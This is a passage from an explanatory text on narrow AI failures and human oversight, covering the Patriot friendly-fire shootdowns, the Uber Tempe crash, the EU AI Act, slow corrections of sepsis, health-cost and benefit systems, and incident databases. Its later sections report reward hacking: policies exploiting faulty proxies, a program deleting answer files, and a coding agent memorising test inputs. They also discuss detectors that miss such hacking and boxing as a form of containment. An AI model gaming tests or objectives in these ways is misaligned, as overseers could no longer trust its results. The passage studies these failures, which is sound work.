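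The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado during the invasion of Iraq, killing both men on board. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, the aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot system misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew's screen showed the missile coming straight at them. They queried the target for the automatic signal that identifies a friendly aircraft and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

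The battery crew had followed the rules of engagement and had the authority to hold fire, but they lacked much of what they needed to review the system's decisions. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no wide picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for one kind of identification signal, and the Tornado's equipment for another kind had a fault unknown to its crew. The software defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly because it covered types from all over the world, not just the known Iraqi threat. The battery crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

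On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official finding that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also misidentified it. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

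The three observers heard one another's reports and presumably relied on similar software, so the second and third opinions added much less information than they seemed to. Three independent observers would have been a strong safeguard, because if each had a 10% chance of mistaking a jet for a missile, all three would do so only one time in a thousand. The published summary did not explain why the operators took the jet for a missile.

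Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in that campaign, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reports that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. Both figures are correct. There were only nine enemy missiles to fire at, so even very rare mistakes about friendly aircraft could account for a large share of the shots.

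Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and none caused damage or loss of life, so the board judged its missile defence a substantial success. But it considered the largely automatic procedures poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. They suited a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation would be the greater danger. The board recommended giving operators more control.

Hawley, a researcher at the Army's own laboratory, traced the problem back to how the Army trained and staffed its crews. Tests before the war had shown that the software could misclassify what it tracked, but this information never made it into the operators' training. That training relied on routine drills, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions. Over some 25 years, the crews' job had changed from operating the system to supervising it, but the Army had not adapted their preparation to match. Hawley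 did diagnose automation bias, but he warned against blaming the operators too much.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied". This shows that reviewers can lose skills they don't use, which is a particular risk when the machine does the routine work. It is weaker evidence that automation caused the decline, because the Army had also chosen to focus its training on ballistic missiles.

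Similar mistakes still occur. In December 2024, the crew of the warship USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy jet for a Houthi cruise missile and shot it down (The War Zone, *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*). *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) attributes the mistake partly to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

### Five seconds in Tempe

The operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, was better placed to intervene than the Patriot crews. She could see the road, knew how to drive, and could take over at any moment by braking or steering. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

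| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
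| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software starts a plan to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a stationary object, or as traffic in the next lane, while she was walking across the road. The designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

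Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only make it less severe. Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies.

The operator probably could have stopped in time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as that road allowed needs about 52 metres to stop from 45 mph, and the car was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

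Phone records show that the car's operator was streaming a television programme. She said that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but it recorded no interaction during the last 19 minutes. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, once for 26.5 continuous seconds. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and people have less reason to keep watching a machine the more often they see it get things right.

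Uber had cut the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019). A camera inside the car recorded the operator, but Uber rarely checked such recordings, and it had given her a performance reward the previous quarter. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to address their complacency as contributing factors.

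Volvo had also fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said that the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but even a much less effective system would have been a better backup than an operator who was watching television.

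After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during tests, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring the operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software so that it kept an object's history and braked hard even when braking could not prevent a collision.

### Does requiring a reviewer help?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 such policies and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the rule gives officials a false sense of security. They may adopt a faulty program they would otherwise have rejected, and when it goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility for the harm.

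In the benefits office, for example, a minister who hears that clerks catch 60% of the program's errors might approve it, but one who hears that review removes 11% of all errors might ask for a better program first. Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned human review works.

A defender of human review can reply that the worst failures happened where the review was badly organized. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and no proper communications, and Uber's operator worked alone with little supervision. Some evidence supports this reply. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the Tempe crash or made it less severe, the most experienced readers of brain scans resisted the false marks, and combinations of people and AI did better where the people were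 stronger than the AI.

None of this evidence is a trial in which a well-designed review process, in ordinary use, outperformed the same system running without one. The reply shows that review can work, but Green objects to policies that assume it will. His demand for evidence in advance is reasonable even if the defenders turn out to be right about many systems.

Evidence of how well human oversight works should be possible to collect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, discusses methods that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how effective oversight is. A checklist can establish that a stop button exists, but not whether anyone would press it in time. To test that, an agency could mix cases with known errors into its clerks' normal work and count how many errors they catch and how many correct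 decisions they overturn.

### Article 14

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine.

The duty was postponed in 2026 and will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. It will take effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already cover.

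The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. These requirements address reviewers' skill and authority more directly than their time or motivation. A maker can build a clear interface and a working stop button, but the hospital or bank that uses the system decides how many cases each reviewer gets in a day.

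The AI Act also requires that reviewers be able to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between the makers of a system and the organisations that use it. Awareness may do little to prevent the bias, since clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even though they knew the system was unreliable.

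The EU AI Act's *Article 14* goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person misses 40% of false matches and they judge independently, only 16% will get past both. The benefit shrinks if the second person knows what the first decided, as the operators near Karbala did. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate, although a false match in those settings could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

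## Finding, correcting and stopping a faulty system after release

When clerks who check benefit claims one at a time miss a pattern of errors, someone has to find the pattern after the AI system's release and get the system corrected. The Wikipedia article on the control problem said that people can "easily" shut down and modify a weak AI system that misbehaves.

Correction has four steps. People have to notice that something is wrong, trace it to the system, decide to act, and make the change. If the fault harms $h$ people a day, the number harmed before the correction is

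$$H=h\,(t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{trace}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{change}}).$$

If an organisation takes 700 days over the first three steps and one day over the last, a faster off switch would save it at most one day. Even in Knight Capital's 45-minute failure, tracing the fault took up some of the time, because staff first removed the wrong code.

The formula assumes that one change fixes every copy at once. Waymo can update its whole fleet, but its fix for how the cars respond to school buses still came about three months after it released the faulty software. A company that sells a program to hundreds of hospitals may have to wait for each one to decide whether to install a fix.

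### Four slow corrections

The first two systems below score patients using models fitted to data. The other two looked for benefit fraud and overpayments, mostly by following human-written rules, so they are evidence about oversight, not machine learning.

| System | Time in use before correction | People affected | Who found the fault | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, first version | About 4 years until a replacement came out; many hospitals kept the old version | Unknown; hundreds of hospitals used it | University researchers | New model, adjusted to each hospital's data |
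| Health-cost algorithm | At least 4 years before the fault became public | Unknown; the software covered about 70 million patients a year | University researchers | Researchers retrained a version; the effect on the product in use is unclear |
| MiDAS, Michigan (rule-based) | Nearly 2 years | Around 40,000 people wrongly accused of fraud | Claimants and their lawyers | Agency stopped making fraud findings without staff |
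| Robodebt, Australia (rule-based) | Over 3 years | About 433,000 people | Benefit recipients, lawyers and tribunal members | Government stopped relying on averaged income alone |

None of these organisations found the fault through its own monitoring and promptly fixed it. That partly reflects the choice of cases, because a fault that a company catches in its first week rarely becomes widely known.

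### A warning that doctors often didn't need

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. A high score triggers an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model caught 843 of these cases and missed 1,709, or 67%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, so about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. Only 183 of the cases it caught were in patients who had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 stays with an alert.

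A common measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The Michigan team measured 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The gap came largely from how success was defined. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one public health agencies use, and ignored scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive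 power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients.

A hospital could easily overlook the problem because the model produces no alert for a patient it misses, and if a doctor spots the sepsis anyway, nobody has an obvious reason to complain about the software. Other hospitals also couldn't assume that the Michigan result applied to them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, which is good. Each hospital needed to test the model on its own patients, but many adopt such tools without doing so.

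Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the first on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version did better in all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers set both versions to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

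That is an improvement, but most alerts are still false. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the first version in August 2025 and 95 using the second, although the technical correction had existed for almost three years. Some of the 100 may have found that the old version worked well enough locally, but Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the new one performed better everywhere they tested it.

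### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Hospitals and insurers use software to identify patients who should get extra help with complicated illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score from one widely used program. Among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

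The program predicted each patient's future health costs as a proxy for how ill the patient was. But because Black patients have less access to care, the American health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients. Suppose it spends \$1,000 per unit of illness on White patients and \$800 on Black patients, and the program selects anyone with a predicted cost of at least \$8,000. A White patient then qualifies at 8 units of illness, while a Black patient does not qualify until 10.

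The cost predictions in this example are perfect for both groups, so comparing them with actual costs would reveal nothing. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. The fault resembles the bad scores that Sims and Krcah gave their virtual creatures, except that nobody could see it by watching the program run. It was also on a far larger scale. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides in the researchers' own words, puts the program's reach at 70 million patients a year. (The figure of 200 million that often appears beside this study refers to all such tools together.)

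The repair was fairly easy once the researchers knew the cause. They retrained the program to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%, according to HealthExec. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 84% figure describes the researchers' version of the program and doesn't show what hospitals and insurers went on using. In October 2019 New York regulators demanded that UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business made the program, stop using it or show that nothing was wrong, and the company defended the product, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

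### Two benefit systems that kept going

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in full in 2016, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's fortnightly income, but the tax office supplied annual income. If the annual figure seemed to conflict with the fortnightly figures and the person supplied no other evidence, the scheme divided the annual figure by 26.

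Someone might earn A\$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose the job and honestly claim benefits in the second half. The scheme would average those earnings over the whole year, treat the person as having earned A\$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and calculate a debt. To refute it, the person might have to find years-old payslips.

Anyone could find this fault with pencil and paper, and nearly all the delay in correcting it was in the government's decision to act. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and tribunal members began ruling against such debts in 2017. The government continued the scheme and did not appeal these rulings; an appeal would have risked a binding judgment. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, the month it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had claimed at least A\$1.7 billion from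 about 433,000 people.

Michigan's unemployment agency started using MiDAS in October 2013. The system looked for mismatches between claims and employers' records, then sent claimants a questionnaire. If they didn't reply in time, it could find them guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, and the state took money from wages and tax refunds.

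In 2015 the agency stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings without staff. The state later reviewed the cases and overturned about 85% of the findings MiDAS had made alone and about 44% of those in which staff were involved. The staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped. Even 44% is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud, and automation bias may be part of the reason.

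Switching off the automatic findings did not help people who had already paid. The agency had to reopen tens of thousands of cases, and in 2022, seven years after the change, Michigan agreed to a \$20 million settlement with some of the people it had accused.

### Recalls of medical devices

Medical devices have a more orderly correction process than benefit systems. Manufacturers in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about recalls that address a health risk, and the FDA publishes them. A recall often means repairing the device or updating its software on site rather than removing it.

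Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function caused 44. Most of the rest concerned physical or biochemical hazards.

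Manufacturers started 79 of the recalls (43.4%) within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices that reach the market by the same route. This may be partly because many AI devices were new in 2024 and had not been on sale long enough for a late recall. Recalls were slow to finish, with 108 still open at the end of the study, 20 of them after more than three years.

Nearly all these devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which doesn't require makers to test a device on patients first. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

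Later work makes this link look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. By then, manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. Half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
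| Without one | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software built into a machine | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The raw recall rate is three times as high for devices without a clinical study as for devices with one. But the rate differs more between standalone software and software inside a machine, and many machine faults have nothing to do with AI. After adjusting for this difference and other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study (interval 1.6% to 16.8%) and a 3.7% chance with one (1.2% to 12.7%). The intervals are very wide, but the researchers still conclude that missing study information raises the risk. They accepted an 80% probability of a higher risk as evidence, which is a lenient test.

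Validation before release probably prevents some faults, though the companies that run validation studies may also be more careful in general. The recall figures also leave out faults that nobody has noticed. In Lee and colleagues' data, companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to release products too early, but the companies may also just have more users to report problems.

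### Recommendation systems that work as designed

A recommendation system can work exactly as its owner intended and still attract complaints for years. People then disagree about whether it has a fault to correct.

In April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. In simplified form, the score of a tweet was

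$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted chance of one kind of engagement and $w_i$ is how much Twitter valued it. People reply to tweets that infuriate them, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the reader was glad to see the tweet.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), tested how much engagement and user satisfaction differ. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each tweet came from.

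The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the latest ones. Political tweets in the ranked list were also 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.24 more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling worse about the other side by 0.17. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 would mean that a random political tweet from the ranked list was more hostile than a random one from the latest tweets about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The effect is modest for one tweet, but people may read thousands.

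Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose for them. This is the most useful finding for judging the system because it compares the proxy with something closer to what users want. It also counters the defence that the ranking only gives people what they ask for, at least on politics.

The evidence for wider harm is weaker. The experiment measured reactions to about 20 tweets at a time on one platform, so it can't show whether months of such tweets change how people vote or treat their neighbours. Milli and colleagues point out that critics once blamed YouTube's recommendations for leading viewers to extreme videos, but later research found that many viewers reached them through subscriptions and links from other sites. Those viewers may already have been looking for such videos.

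Changing the ranking would have been technically easy. Twitter users could turn it off for themselves at any time by switching to the latest tweets. But Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, which gave the company a reason to keep it. There is also no obviously correct replacement. When Milli and colleagues ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but users may have seen more political content they agreed with.

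### What incident databases count

A public record of failures might help if organisations are slow to find their own faults. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts reports from anyone, and human editors decide whether each case qualifies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects cases from news in several languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026.

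The count has kept rising in 2026. Daniel Atherton, who writes for the database, reports in two *AI Incident Roundup* posts 108 new entries for November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 for May to July 2026. Judging by the entry numbers, there were 109 for February to April.

Like the 2016 timeline of AI failures, these counts don't show whether the rate of failure is rising. The count is roughly

$$N=U\times r\times q,$$

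where $U$ is how much people use AI, $r$ is the rate of harmful incidents per use and $q$ is the share of incidents that end up in the database. The 2025 count was 55% higher than the 2024 count. If use doubled over that time and $q$ stayed the same, the rate of harm *fell* by about 22%. If use grew by less than 55%, the rate rose. Nobody has a good figure for total use.

The share of harms that gets recorded can change over time, as can the amount of use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a case must pass through to be counted. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and keep a record. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If the share of cases passing each filter rose from 50% to 54%, the number of recorded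 cases would rise by 59% with no change in the amount of harm.

Editors' choices also affect the numbers. At least 15 of the 148 entries for May to July concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and went back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Many of the new entries describe older events, including one from 2021.

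News coverage also affects incident counts. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the database relies on media reports, almost all of them in English, and captures only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media. OECD (2025) observes that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The Stanford report includes a survey that doesn't rely on the press, in which the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

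*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* estimates how long reports usually take to arrive and adjusts recent months' counts for incidents not yet reported. It also uses internet search data to separate changes in risk from changes in public attention. The severity of incidents is harder to judge. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers rated the severity of harm in ten incidents, and their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

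The totals are even less informative about narrow systems. Most of the 148 entries involve faked images and voices, chatbots, or false citations in legal and other documents. Only 31 are in the three groups closest to narrow systems at work: machines in the physical world, automated decisions by institutions, and pricing or employment software. Slow, widely spread harms seldom get into a database. For example, a patient whom the health-cost algorithm ranked too low would probably never have known there was anything to report.

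## Whether narrowness or weakness does the containing

The narrow systems described so far caused harm while doing their jobs. Driverless cars hit people and pricing programs kept prices high, but no pricing program started trading shares or reading its owner's e-mail. Three explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

A chess program illustrates all of them. It has few ways to act, since its only output is a move. It represents nothing outside its task, because its data describe only pieces on squares, not the computer it runs on. And its search may be too weak to find a harmful strategy, if there is one.

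These explanations predict different results when the program changes. With a thousand times more computing power, a program contained by few channels or missing knowledge will play better chess and otherwise stay the same, while one contained by weak search will come closer to any harmful strategy within its reach. Giving the program permission to write files should be dangerous if it was contained by few channels, and fairly harmless if it was contained by missing knowledge.

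Lack of knowledge is poor protection against trial and error, though. One of GenProg's programs deleted the files holding the correct answers, although GenProg had no representation of what an answer file was. Lack of knowledge probably protects better against strategies that need planning, such as persuading a person to do something.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes deliberately imposing similar limits on a superintelligence. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, describes "boxing", which restricts a system's contact with the world, and "stunting", which restricts its abilities or information. A boxed system must still affect the world to be useful, and a strong system that is stunted may still infer a lot from little information. A chess program can be tightly restricted and remain useful because people only want moves from it.

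### Stronger systems with faulty scores

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulations to test what happens when a system gets stronger but its proxy objective stays faulty. In the first, a learned policy controls a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the second, it tightens or loosens social distancing rules during a COVID-19 epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it plays the Atari game Riverraid, flying a plane along a river. In the fourth, it gives insulin to a simulated person with diabetes every five minutes.

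The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies for these simulations. They trained neural networks on each proxy, varying the networks' size (the number of adjustable parameters) by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and then measured the true reward.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
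| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of travel time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival with little shooting, instead of points | No | No |
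| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The case with average speed is the easiest to work through. Cars from a slip road have to merge onto a motorway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are on the motorway and the learned policy controls one car that wants to join. If it merges, everyone slows down a little and all 21 cars travel at 25 m/s. If it stops on the slip road, the other 20 travel at 30 m/s, and the average speed is

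$$\frac{20\times30+0}{21}\approx28.6\ \text{m/s}.$$

Stopping therefore gets the better score. Over 3 km, however, the average trip takes 120 seconds if the car merges. If it stops, the other cars need 100 seconds each, and if the stranded car eventually takes 1,200 seconds, the average is

$$\frac{20\times100+1200}{21}\approx152\ \text{s}.$$

The average trip gets longer whenever the stranded car takes more than 520 seconds. Below that, stopping would save time overall but delay one car's passengers.

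In the experiment, the smaller networks learned to merge and the larger ones learned to stop. Both had the same controls, so the larger networks did not do more damage because they had more ways to act. Stopping a car doesn't seem to need a large network either, so the smaller networks could presumably have represented that policy, but training did not lead them to it. This is good evidence that weak search can keep a fault in a score from showing.

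Pan and colleagues also varied three other aspects of capability, each in a single simulation. When they trained Riverraid agents for longer, the true reward first rose and then fell. When they let the traffic policy choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. This is the closest the experiment comes to adding channels. When they gave the epidemic policy better information by increasing testing for infection, the true reward tended to fall slightly.

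### How much the falls in true reward mean

Some of the five falls depend on a debatable choice of true objective. In the epidemic, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions imposed before people see signs of infection may be politically damaging. Many public health officials would probably prefer the larger network's policy.

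The diabetes case is similar. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so treatment cost more. Pan and colleagues took cost as the true objective, from a poorer patient's point of view. At their prices, one emergency visit (\$1,350) costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin (\$0.32 each). In later work, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead uses the patient's expected cost as the faulty proxy, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes the task as putting the patient's health first.

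The three least debatable failures all come from the traffic simulator, so they are limited evidence for a general law. In four of the nine cases, larger networks did no harm. As the networks grew, agents rewarded for surviving in Riverraid with little shooting flew more skilfully, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, though some exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of a level. The result for longer training in Riverraid also does not fit well with the table, because it used the proxy with too little weight on smooth movement, for which larger networks caused no fall.

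A summary in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says only that reward hacking becomes more likely as capabilities increase. This fairly describes the average result but leaves out the four cases.

The sudden falls are a problem for anyone monitoring a system as it improves. Pan and colleagues tested automatic detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one, usually a small network. Guessing would score 50%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The detector that did best on the epidemic task scored 88% there but only 57% on one of the traffic tasks.

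### Why later results point both ways

Later teams have mostly reused these simulations to test definitions and remedies. *Correlated Proxies* finds that its proxies for traffic, the epidemic and diabetes all agree fairly well with the true reward under a sensible starting policy, yet optimising them still leads to reward hacking. This supports the claim that a reasonable-looking score can fail when a system is optimised for it, but the paper doesn't repeat the comparison of network sizes.

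The closest tests of size come from language models, which are general-purpose systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained models to score highly on a learned reward model, and used the score from a second reward model to stand in for the true objective. As training moved a model further from its starting point, this second score rose and then fell. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from this training than one with 1.2 billion, but its second score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point. The researchers warn that some of their other internal findings contradict this result.

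In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) at the company Weco AI gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests of individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates reward hacking, though some of it may be ordinary incompetence. One agent clearly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

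These results are compatible with Pan's because stronger search brings a system closer to the highest-scoring behaviour, which may be good or bad. A program that works passes all the visible tests, so a better programmer can get full marks honestly. In the traffic case, stopping the car scores higher than merging, and a better optimiser is more likely to discover this.

The system must also be able to find the honest solution. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that most of the language models it tested hacked more as tasks became harder. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that one small model stopped returning to hacking when the researchers made the problems easier, while a weaker solver relapsed. But even in coding, greater capability isn't always enough. Once an agent passes all the visible tests, they give it no further reason to finish the job, and Zhao and colleagues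 found that longer search did not reliably close the gap.

### Superhuman on the board

Chess and Go programs are the best evidence that strong search can be harmless. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, and Go programs passed the best humans about twenty years later. Both have become much stronger since then, but none is known to have done anything in a match except play, so something other than weakness must be containing them.

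The scores and training of game-playing systems both help contain them. The score measures what the designers want. A system such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learns by playing against itself inside a program that accepts only legal moves, so its training never includes any other action that might help it win.

However, the rules of a game don't always fully describe the channel. The evolved network that played tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board made only legal moves, but it crashed its opponents' programs by choosing a square so distant that they ran out of memory. It had only one kind of action, but an unlimited number of possible moves. A Go program can't exhaust an opponent's memory this way because the board has only 361 points.

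The game programs have few channels and also lack knowledge, so it is hard to tell which of these limits contains them. A better comparison would use the same games with a different kind of player. *CheatBench* (2026) gives general-purpose agents chess and Go positions, along with access to files that could alter the game.

### Beating KataGo

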